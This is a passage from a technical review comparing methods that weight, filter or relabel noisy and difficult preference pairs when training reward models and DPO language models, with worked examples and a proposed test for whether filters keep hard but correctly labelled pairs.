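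The learned weights also mostly rise with the margin, so the misleading warfarin pair would get a low weight, and close pairs get intermediate weights. The sum of the two scores doesn't help much, because flipping a label reverses the margin's sign but leaves the sum unchanged. The 60% threshold excludes every pair with a margin between −0.4 and 0.4, so these pairs don't directly affect how the weights are tuned. On HH-RLHF, the filter removed 44% of the pairs.

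### Agreement with similar examples

SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. One collection contains responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predictions. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

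cost = squared distance between the texts' embeddings + loss of label i against prediction j.

Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them and leaves out those that fit worst. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. In each training step, the amount of label i matched to prediction j becomes the weight on the loss between them.

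Suppose the one-line warfarin warning is labelled good, but the model gives it only a 20% chance of being good. Matching the label to the model's prediction for that warning gives a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.61. If the model gives a 90% chance to a similar warning about alcohol and sleeping pills, and the embedding distance adds 0.3, matching the label to that prediction gives a total of only −log 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.41, so the label is likely to stay in the training data. The label that calls "365" a good answer would be dropped if the model gives low scores to all similar wrong answers. This is an advantage over a rule based on the pair's own loss. But an example without close neighbours can get a low total only from its own prediction, so the Faroese label would again depend on its own loss. Each prediction can also be matched to at most one full label in total, so the warfarin warning needs enough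 well-predicted neighbours.

The tests used single responses labeled good or bad. Pan and colleagues converted ratings from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into these labels and flipped 20% of them at random in the main experiment. They then trained a small network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model. The table shows the mean squared error on unaltered test labels, where lower is better.

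| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| SelectiveRM without embedding distance | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving out high-loss labels. The embedding distance, which could protect a misleading example, reduced the error by another 0.002 to 0.005. This gain may be small because the test used random flips, which leave most of an example's neighbours correctly labelled and seldom require a careful comparison. Further experiments used flip rates from 5% to 20%, sometimes with different rates for good and bad responses, but the flips were still random within each class.

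Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels agree better with similar examples than wrong ones do, and that noise resembling a systematic pattern could break this. If annotators flip most labels on short medical warnings, the wrong labels will agree with those of similar examples. The quota adds another risk, because the same rule would leave out 39% of HH-RLHF, the share Cleanlab flagged, even if many of the flags are false.

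### The confidence of a smaller model

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replaces most human labels with those of a small language model. The small model, with 125 or 500 million parameters, learns from 30% of the human-labelled pairs and then picks a winner for each of the rest. A larger model trains on these new labels with the weight

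2σ(m) − 1,

where m is the small model's score for its chosen winner minus its score for the loser. A margin of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a margin of 1.5 gives 0.64, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91.

The small models agreed with human labels on only about 65% of pairs. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the larger models' answers above those of the models they started from. With labels from 30% of the human data, CW-PO averaged 68.8% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 70.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on all the human labels gave 66.4% and 65.1%. Weighting averaged 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence. All these results come from single runs.

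The treatment of close pairs explains part of this. Afzali and colleagues also tried the plain weight σ(m), which never falls below 0.5 because m can't be negative here. It averaged 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for the rule that gives near-ties a weight close to zero. Down-weighting close pairs therefore helped when a weak model had labelled them, but it is uncertain whether it would also help with careful human labels.

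CW-PO would repair the mislabelled leap-year pair if the small model scored "366" higher by 1.5, and would give the corrected label a weight of 0.64. But if the small model also scored the reassuring page above the warfarin warning by 1.5, CW-PO would replace a correct label with a wrong one and give it the same weight. The evaluation may not reveal this error, since the reward model that scored the answers could also favour polished text. The main comparisons used no artificially flipped labels. Their noise came from the published human labels and the small model's mistakes, which are probably more systematic than random flips.

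None of these experiments measured how much weight misleading but correctly labelled pairs lost, so the table's judgments about those pairs are based on how each rule works.

| Signal | Noisy easy pair | Close pair | Misleading pair | Noise in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss, σ(m) | Low weight | Medium weight | Low weight | Random flips, 20–40% |
| High loss, robust optimisation | High weight | Raised weight | High weight | Published labels |
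| Two models, CRM | Usually dropped | Often dropped | Dropped if both models share the bias | None added, or random flips of 20% and 40% |
| Training history | Low weight if the margin stays negative | Grouped with noise by Zhang and colleagues | Kept if similar pairs correct the model in time | Published labels |
| Rewording, PACMR-DPO | Low weight, but barely lower on HH-RLHF at 40% flips | Medium weight | Low weight | Random flips, 20–40% |
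| Similar examples, SelectiveRM | Usually dropped | Depends on each response's own label | Kept if the model rates similar responses correctly | Random flips, 5–20% |
| Small model's confidence, CW-PO | Label corrected | Weight near zero | Label reversed if the small model is misled | Published labels and the small model's errors |

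## Do reward models gain or lose when hard examples are dropped?

Dropping hard examples usually raises average scores, but it can weaken specific skills. In one experiment, a language model trained on the easier half of its preference pairs won more than twice as many comparisons on a chat benchmark as one trained on all of them, but scored less than half as high on grade-school mathematics. Researchers define "hard" differently, and most test their filters by training a language model with DPO rather than by training a reward model.

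### What each slice of the data teaches a reward model

The most direct evidence on reward models comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on them. Others were close to zero. In one pair with an average margin of 0.003, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user was looking for.

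The team then sorted the pairs by average margin, cut them into ten equal slices of about 15,000, and trained a reward model from scratch on each slice.

| Slice, from lowest to highest margin | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 50% |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Highest 60% | Well above 50%, though the top tenth did not do best |

The team calls the lowest fifth incorrect and the next fifth ambiguous. It also asked GPT-4 to label validation pairs, which were sorted by margin and split into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the human labels in the group with the lowest margins, 54% in a group with margins near zero and 96% in the group with the highest.

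However, a reward model trained on a slice can score below 50% even if the slice's labels are right. In the Arena votes, the preferred response was the shorter one 40% of the time, so a reward model that learned only "shorter is better" would get about 40% of such votes right. A slice chosen because ten reward models disagree with its labels probably contains many votes for short answers, both careless and careful, and a model trained on it alone may learn little beyond a preference for short answers. Flipping the labels would then raise validation accuracy whether or not the original labels were right, because the flipped pairs would favor longer answers, as most votes do. GPT-4's judgment is better evidence, but GPT-4 may also favor long answers, as the reward models do.

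The result for the next fifth doesn't show that close pairs are useless either. If 60% of competent judges prefer one lentil soup recipe to another, 40% of single votes go to the other, so 15,000 votes on pairs this close carry only a weak signal. When the team trained on the slice between 30% and 40%, a loss term that favors wider score gaps on clearer pairs improved accuracy slightly, while softened labels made almost no difference.

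The team also trained on the full dataset and compared ordinary training with versions that flipped or softened the suspicious labels. They measured accuracy on the original human labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. Ordinary training did best on the original human labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps, which the team attributes to overfitting to noise. Its accuracy fluctuated on the other two sets. The versions with flipped or softened labels were steadier and did better overall. Nearly all of the differences came from validation pairs with low margins, so which method is better depends on whether people or GPT-4 labelled those pairs correctly.

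The low-loss half of HH-RLHF also gave Zhang and colleagues a reward model that learned faster and generalised better in their CRM experiments.

### Removing close pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a different filter in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They train a reward model on all the data, compute the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest differences. This filter drops the soup recipes but keeps a pair with a margin of −1.5, because the difference is absolute.

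They trained new reward models on the filtered HH-RLHF pairs and used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. For 512 prompts, GPT-4 then compared each language model's answer with the dataset's preferred response. The table shows the win rates and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
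| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the one with the best win rate, so these numbers are somewhat inflated. With 512 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points. A random 60% of the data beat the full dataset by 4.5 points with Mistral, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. The gains of about 10 points for the two larger models are harder to attribute to chance.

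The reward models' accuracy on 1,000 test pairs stayed about the same as the filter grew stricter. Their "calibrated accuracy", which converts score differences into probabilities, rose, but it can rise when a model becomes more confident without ranking any more pairs correctly. The filter may still have helped the language model, since wider score differences give reinforcement learning a clearer signal.

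Lin and colleagues also argue from theory that the best data has a high and consistent p, the probability that repeated labelling would favour the better response. The loss on a single label for the better response differs from the loss averaged over many labels by (1 − p) × m, where m is the margin. They reach their conclusion by splitting the mean square of this difference into one factor that depends on p and another that depends on m. But the split is valid only if p and m are independent, and in the Bradley-Terry model p = σ(m). Without the split, the difference is 0.09 at a margin of 0.2, 0.28 at 1.3 and 0.14 at 3, so close pairs contribute least. This makes sense because a pair with equal scores has the same loss whichever response the annotator picks.

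Label quality is a better reason to drop close pairs from HH-RLHF. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with fewer than half of the dataset's labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Dropping labels that are close to random does little harm, as in the simulations by Gao, Alon and Metzler. The result might be different for a dataset whose close pairs were labeled carefully.

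Even on HH-RLHF, win rates generally fell once the filter kept less than 50 to 60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had by then learned "a relatively simplified preference".

### Which response pairs teach most

Other researchers construct their own preference pairs, which lets them control how far apart the responses are. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt from a language model and scored them with ArmoRM. They picked seven responses for each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven make 21 kinds of pair. They trained four language models on each kind with DPO, 84 runs in total, and measured win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark of 805 prompts.

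These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where SD stands for standard deviation.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Mean + 2 SD | 25.9% |
| Mean + 2 SD | Mean + 1 SD | 34.6% |
| Mean | Mean − 2 SD | 38.8% |
| Mean + 1 SD | Mean − 1 SD | 43.7% |
| Mean + 2 SD | Mean | 47.8% |
| Mean + 2 SD | Mean − 2 SD | 48.2% |
| Highest | Lowest | 43.1% |

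Xiao and colleagues found that models improved least when trained on pairs of responses close in quality, but pairs of the highest- and lowest-rated responses did not give the best results either. Training loss was lowest on these widest-gap pairs, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting. They also report that no kind of pair left a model worse than it had been before training.

The third, fourth and fifth rows all have a gap of 2 SD, but their win rates differ by up to 9 points, rising with the quality of the preferred response. This happens because DPO trains the language model directly on the preferred text. A reward model only has to rank the two responses, so it may learn as much from two mediocre answers as from a pair that contains an excellent one. DPO results may therefore overstate how much a reward model would gain from dropping the same pairs.

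The experiment also can't show how useful human labels on close pairs are, because ArmoRM chose every winner. When two responses have nearly equal scores, its choice may be little better than chance.

### Removing pairs beyond the model's capacity

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that correctly labelled pairs do harm when they are too difficult for a particular model. Its method, Selective DPO, has three steps.

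1. Split the dataset into random halves and train a reference model on each half with DPO. Do this three times, which gives six reference models.
2. Compute the loss on each pair under the three reference models that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easy to difficult.

Training on only the easier half of the UltraFeedback pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out difficult pairs rather than from sorting.

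Gao and colleagues give two reasons to think wrong labels are not the main problem. Correcting labels with ArmoRM raised the two win rates by only 0.6 and 0.4 points, and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% in a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs did not help. The flipping test is weak because flipping a whole group helps only if more than half its labels are wrong. If 45% were wrong, flipping would leave 55% wrong. Difficult pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner set, so wrong labels probably explain part of the harm.

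The better evidence for a capacity limit is that the best share of data to keep grew with model size, from 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the difficulty of its training pairs than using its own. The weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a small reward model and reused for larger ones may have the same problem.

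Gao and colleagues also examined some pairs near the point where performance started to fall, at about 60% of the data. The labels of these pairs were correct, but the tasks required arithmetic or other languages. One task was to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another was to translate from Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest pairs, some labels were wrong, and the preferred responses were wordy and cluttered with emojis.

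Dropping the harder part of such data should make a model worse at mathematics. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. SimPO and WPO are variants of DPO that don't discard the harder half.

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | WPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 48.8% |
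| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 42.5% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 80.4% |

Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four models, but only Mistral had a large loss that the other variants didn't share. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, adding pairs close to the point they had identified, Mistral's score rose 14 points to 28.6%. Part of the loss came from format, because the Mistral model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept.

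Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. Filtering by loss could cause this by removing more of the pairs that the shorter response won, a skew like the one in the length audit but in the opposite direction. They attribute the tendency to a possible bias in the data and did not test whether the filter makes it worse.

### Giving hard pairs more weight

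Some developers have done the opposite and made hard pairs count more. The idea comes from focal loss, a computer vision method that multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, the multiplier is 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, 0.45 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.82 for a margin of −1.5. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained with a ranking loss based on this idea, to keep the model from overfitting to the many easy pairs in the data. The loss does not address wrong labels, which would also get a high weight.

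Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, found that emphasising the pairs the model ranked wrongly gave worse results than plain DPO, while emphasising the pairs it ranked correctly gave better ones. Emphasising the correctly ranked pairs with a multiplier of p^0.05 raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for a Llama 3 model and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a Mistral model. They cite earlier work which found that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranked wrongly before training, even though its gradient emphasises them, so effort spent on those pairs may be wasted.

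This is weaker evidence for dropping hard pairs than it seems, because p^0.05 is a mild correction. By the gradient formula that Liu and colleagues derive, a pair with a margin of −1.5 keeps 84% of the gradient it would have under plain DPO, and the gradient is largest for pairs with a margin of about −2.2. Only pairs the model gets very wrong lose much influence. The opposite setting used γ = 1, a far stronger change to the loss, so the comparison is uneven.

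Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, raises the influence of close pairs. The method first trains a reward model, then gives each pair in DPO the weight

w = σ(c × m) / σ(m),

where m is the reward model's margin. The coefficient c is above 1 if the margin is smaller in size than a threshold τ, and below 1 if it is larger. Pairs with a margin of −τ or lower keep a weight of 1, because the formula would otherwise give them enormous weights.

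Suppose τ = 1 and c falls from about 1.7 for equal scores towards 0.5 for very large margins. A correct label on a close pair (m = 0.2) gets a weight of 1.05, and a wrong label on the same pair (m = −0.2) gets 0.94. In a large dataset with both kinds of label, this widens the learned score gap from 0.2 to 0.31, by the same logic as Qu and colleagues' theorem on the ratio of two weights. The method therefore widens the reward model's existing score gap on a close pair, even when the gap is in the wrong direction. If the model scores the worse response slightly higher, the correct label gets the lower weight. The warfarin and leap-year pairs, both at −1.5, keep their full weight.

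Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model. It beat β-DPO, which adjusts the strength of training for each batch, by about 5 points in net win rate at standard settings and by 11.3 points when the model's output was most random. Most of the gain came from amplifying close pairs. This is a narrow test, and whether the gains came from close pairs with correct labels can't be determined from this design.

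An experiment in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, shows that average accuracy can hide a drop on pairs of similar responses. Meta's researchers added a term to the reward model's loss to widen the score gap when annotators had a stronger preference. A larger term raised accuracy on pairs with clearly different responses but lowered it on pairs with similar ones. The Fudan team recommends a similar term for nearly all preference data, based on overall accuracy.

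### Do the results conflict?

The table shows how each method treats two kinds of hard pair. The last column covers both the mislabelled leap-year pair and the correctly labelled warfarin pair, because no method distinguishes them when their margins are equal.

| Method | What it trains | Close pair, correct label, margin 0.2 | Both pairs with margin −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels with negative margins | Reward model | Kept | Labels reversed |
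| Keeping large score differences | Reward model or DPO | Dropped | Kept |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | Reward model | Loss × 0.45 | Loss × 0.82 |
| Selective DPO | DPO | Kept if its loss is below the cut-off | Dropped |
| FocalPO | DPO | Keeps 94% of its pull | Keep 84% of their pull |
| Margin Adaptive DPO, with the settings above | DPO | Weight 1.05 | Weight 1 |

Improvements were reported whether the pairs in the last column were flipped, kept or dropped, so they can't all come from handling misleading pairs well. More likely, crowd labels are poor at both low and negative margins, so each filter removes or repairs some noise, and misleading pairs are too rare to affect the average.

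Xiao and Rho seem to disagree about close pairs, but Xiao and colleagues trained on close pairs alone, while Rho gave them more influence in a dataset that also contains clear pairs. Close pairs could be a poor main source of training data and still be a useful addition. The same applies to the slices of HH-RLHF from which a reward model learned nothing when trained on them alone.

The two focal methods conflict more directly, because one emphasises the pairs that the model ranks wrongly and the other reduces their influence. The difference between reward models and DPO may explain this. A high-loss pair can be harmful in DPO because its preferred response is badly written, as with the emoji-filled answers that Gao and colleagues found, and DPO trains the language model to write like that. A reward model only scores responses, so such a pair may do less harm. This explanation is untested,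 because none of these studies ran the same filter on the same data with both kinds of training. Gao and colleagues also caution that they designed and validated their principle only for DPO.

The chat benchmarks may also understate the harm from dropping hard examples, because they use GPT-4 Turbo or ArmoRM as the judge and, as with DORM's win rates, the judge may miss a decline on misleading cases. The GSM8K scores and Meta's breakdown by strength of preference are the only results here that isolate difficult cases. Both show some loss, and neither measures misleading pairs.

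### Whose preferences does a filter remove?

A filter that favors the majority can also remove the votes of a minority with consistent preferences. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones, and that 1,000 similar pairs have one vote each. A well-fitted reward model gives the 800 votes for detailed answers a margin of 1.39 and the 200 votes for short answers a margin of −1.39. Dropping negative margins removes exactly the 200 minority votes, so the reward model then trains on unanimous data. Flipping the minority votes is worse, because they then count for the majority. The filter by Lin and colleagues would keep all 1,000 votes. If annotators were split 55 to 45, however, the margins would be 0.2 and −0.2, and the filter would probably drop every vote.

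There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so nobody can tell from the labels whether the quarter of pairs with negative average margins came from careless annotators or from people with different tastes. In the Fudan experiment, reward models trained on flipped or softened labels agreed less with the original human labels than ordinarily trained models did. Some of that lost agreement may have been with valid minority views. The team used GPT-4's labels as a check, but these can't show whether it was, because they represent only one judge.

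Evidence is mixed on whether small score differences indicate disagreement. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4's 12 verdicts on a pair split more often when the score difference was small, but this measures GPT-4's consistency, not human disagreement. In the *Diverging Preferences* study, small score differences detected human disagreement no better than chance. On that evidence, dropping pairs with small differences would remove contested and uncontested pairs at similar rates, while dropping pairs with negative margins, where the rejected response scores higher, would still mainly remove the preferences of outvoted annotators.

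Lin and colleagues kept the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs fixed while they filtered, so that filtering could not shift the balance between the two criteria. A developer could do the same for groups of annotators, but only if the dataset records who gave each label.

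## How can one check that a weighting method keeps hard valid examples?

Few of the experiments described so far measured how much weight hard, correctly labelled pairs lose. A developer can measure this loss by adding a few hundred pairs with known labels to the training pool and comparing the weights the method gives them. This works for any method that weights or filters pairs.

### A test with four groups

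1. Ask experts to label several hundred pairs from the pool, with time and tools to check facts, and to mark each pair as easy or hard. They shouldn't see the reward model's margins. Otherwise the hard group may simply contain the pairs that the model gets wrong.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of the easy pairs and a random half of the hard pairs.
3. Return all the pairs to the training pool, keep them out of the validation set, and run the weighting method as usual.
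4. Compare the weights of the four groups: easy correct, easy flipped, hard correct and hard flipped.

A good method gives low weights to both flipped groups and normal weights to both correct groups. If hard correct and hard flipped pairs get equally low weights, the method is detecting difficulty rather than label errors. The table illustrates the test on the low-loss rule, which sets the weight to σ(m), using invented margins for three kinds of pair.

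| Kind of pair | Margin under the correct label | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Close | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Misleading | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The rule works on easy pairs, barely separates the labels on close pairs, and favours the wrong label on misleading pairs. If the hard group mixed close and misleading pairs equally, the averages would be 0.37 for correct labels and 0.63 for flipped ones, which would hide the difference between the two kinds. Experts should therefore also record why a pair is hard.

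The developer can run the method a second time with the other half of the labels flipped. This doubles the compute, but every pair then appears once with each label, so a difference in weight can't come from the topic or style. The text-feature function by Driss and colleagues would fail this version of the test if the order of the responses didn't depend on the label, because it would give a pair the same weight in both runs. A method with one weight per dataset would fail too, unless the developer made each group a separate dataset.

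A test with 100 pairs in each group is large enough to distinguish a method that flags 16% of hard valid pairs from one that flags 60%, because the standard error of the share flagged is at most 5 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues partly made this check when they compared hard and noisy samples in the DORM paper, but they did not report the final weights of the two groups.

Random flips are also easier to find than many real errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses 19 classification datasets whose wrong labels come from simple labelling rules, on the grounds that such errors are more realistic than random flips. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) benchmarks detectors on both kinds of noise and confirms that the kind of noise matters. For preference data, a developer could repeat the test by relabelling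 a random half of the pairs with a rule such as "the longer response wins". The rule would reverse the label on the warfarin question and leave many easy pairs unchanged.

### What precision hides

Suppose a pool has 100,000 pairs, of which 20,000 are mislabelled, 10,000 are hard and valid, and 70,000 are easy and valid. The table compares three filters that find the same number of mislabelled pairs.

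| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pairs flagged | 16,800 (84%) | 16,800 (84%) | 16,800 (84%) |
| Hard valid pairs flagged | 1,600 (16%) | 6,000 (60%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Easy valid pairs flagged | 1,400 (2%) | 1,400 (2%) | 0 |
| All flagged pairs | 19,800 | 24,200 | 19,800 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are truly wrong | 85% | 69% | 85% |
| Share of wrong labels in the remaining data | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
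| Hard valid pairs left | 8,400 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

Filter B removes most of the hard data, yet it would pass most checks. More than two-thirds of its flags are correct, and it cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 4%, almost as far as filter A does. Filters A and C flag the same number of pairs with the same precision, but C removes nearly twice as many hard pairs.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) scores methods on how well they separate wrong labels from right ones, so its scores don't show which kinds of right labels a method flags by mistake. The paper also notes that removing flagged examples can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often hurt more than extra data helps. Filter B might well raise average accuracy for this reason.

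### How the validation set decides the outcome

A validation set protects misleading pairs only if it contains enough of them. Suppose the gradient of a training pair like the warfarin one has a dot product of +0.5 with the average gradient of misleading validation pairs and −0.05 with that of ordinary ones. The pair's weight rises only if misleading pairs make up more than 9% of the validation set. A random sample of everyday prompts may well contain a smaller share.

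A few wrong labels in the validation set can cancel the effect of many correct ones. If the model already ranks an easy pair correctly with a margin of 3, a correct validation label pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.05, while a wrong one pushes it down with a strength of 0.95, so one wrong label offsets about 20 correct ones. If 5% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the two effects cancel and the easy part of the validation set gives almost no guidance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DORM depends on accurate validation labels, and argue that the set is small enough for developers to afford careful human annotation.

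Reusing the same validation pairs for many decisions also makes the chosen setting look better than it is. If a developer compares 20 equally good settings on 100 pairs, and the true accuracy is 65%, the top-scoring setting will look about 9 points too accurate. With 3,000 pairs, the error is about 1.6 points. Both figures assume that the settings' errors are independent, so the real inflation is smaller when similar models make the same mistakes. Driss and colleagues avoided this inflation in their final result by using a separate test set, although the weights still overfitted to the Expert target.

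A validation set that includes prompts from a public benchmark, such as RewardBench, will also inflate the score on that benchmark, because the method raises the weight of training pairs that help on those prompts. This happens even if the training data contains no benchmark pairs. Developers should check their validation sets for overlap with benchmarks, including reworded prompts. Driss and colleagues verified that their target and test sets shared no examples with each other or with the training pools.

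### Does reward-model accuracy predict the language model's quality?

Developers use reward models to train language models, so the final check is whether the language model improves. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares four ways to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before choosing the better response. It uses each reward model to train the same initial language model on the same prompts with the same settings, and evaluators independent of the reward models judge the results. A developer could compare a weighted and an unweighted reward model in the same way.

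Other work suggests that accuracy is a poor substitute for this experiment. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some don't affect training and a few help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, variants of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually correlate better with the quality of the trained language model, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it the "proxy gap", and reports that its own benchmark of personal preferences tracks that quality better than others.

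In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the language model kept improving on tests of chat, science, coding and instruction-following, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed.

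A reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it has bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A stricter score, which requires both the choice and the reason to be right, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the language model trained with the reward model, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

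These correlations seem to come from only seven reward models, so a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Training Qwen3-14B further on labels alone lowered the stricter score on all three benchmarks, yet the resulting language model did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1).

An ordinary reward model gives no reasons to inspect, but misleading pairs reveal when it relies on a bad one, because it then chooses the wrong response. A weighting method that discards these pairs could produce a reward model like RRM-32B with no drop in average accuracy.

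A reward model's accuracy is more informative when the benchmark resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the language models' results, while their accuracy on CARE, a benchmark built to test cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

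The data in *RewardBench 2* (2025) also show that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to differences among good reward models. Among eight reward models that the paper classes as strong, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model. The correlation between benchmark score and language model score works out at about −0.2, or about 0.35 when the reward models instead picked the best of several responses.

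In DORM's experiments, by contrast, the higher a competing reward model scored on RewardBench, the less often DORM's language model beat the one trained on the competing model's labels. This is probably because the reward models only labelled a fixed set of responses for DPO, so the language model could not learn to produce new responses that the reward model overrates, as it can in reinforcement learning.

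### Low weights instead of deletion

A simple safeguard is a minimum weight, so that no pair is dropped entirely. Suppose a developer uses filter B but gives the flagged pairs a weight of 0.1. The 6,000 flagged hard pairs then count as 600, and the 16,800 flagged wrong labels count as 1,680. The share of wrong labels in the weighted data rises from 4.2% to 6.2%. If the flags never change, this is a poor choice, because it adds 2.8 wrong labels for every hard pair it keeps.

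The evidence for soft weights is mostly indirect. Driss and colleagues got a lower test loss with learned weights on the whole pool than with the best selection method, but the two methods also scored pairs differently, so the gain may not come from keeping every pair. Setting the lowest learned weights to zero and retraining would isolate the benefit of keeping those pairs.

A minimum weight is more useful if the method can later raise the weight of an example it first scored low. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to choose questions for DPO. The method groups similar questions, estimates each group's value from samples, and adds a bonus for groups it has seldom sampled, so a group with a low first estimate can be sampled again. The full method performed as well as training on all the data, with about a third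 of the computation. However, it was designed to avoid redundant data, and the experiments don't show whether the bonus recovered hard pairs.

### A balanced validation set and separate results

A developer can balance a validation set between easy and hard pairs without changing the goal of training. If 10% of real prompts lead to hard pairs, a random validation set of 1,000 pairs would contain about 100 hard ones. The developer could instead collect 500 easy and 500 hard pairs and give the two groups 90% and 10% of the validation loss. The expected loss stays the same, but its standard error is 2.2 times smaller on hard pairs and about a third larger on easy pairs. The main extra work is finding and checking 400 more hard pairs. Topics can be balanced in the same way.

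Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a way to find such pairs, which they use to choose training data for labelling. They test the current reward model on pairs that people have verified, and retrieve similar unverified pairs for each one. If the model gives the right answer a probability p of at most 0.5, they retrieve eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. They would retrieve eight for a pair like the warfarin one, with a margin of −1.5, four for a close pair with a margin of 0.2, and one for an easy pair with a margin of 3.

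There is less evidence on how the validation set's mix of easy and hard examples affects the learned weights. Zhang and colleagues found that larger validation sets gave DORM higher scores, but they did not vary the mix of difficulty.

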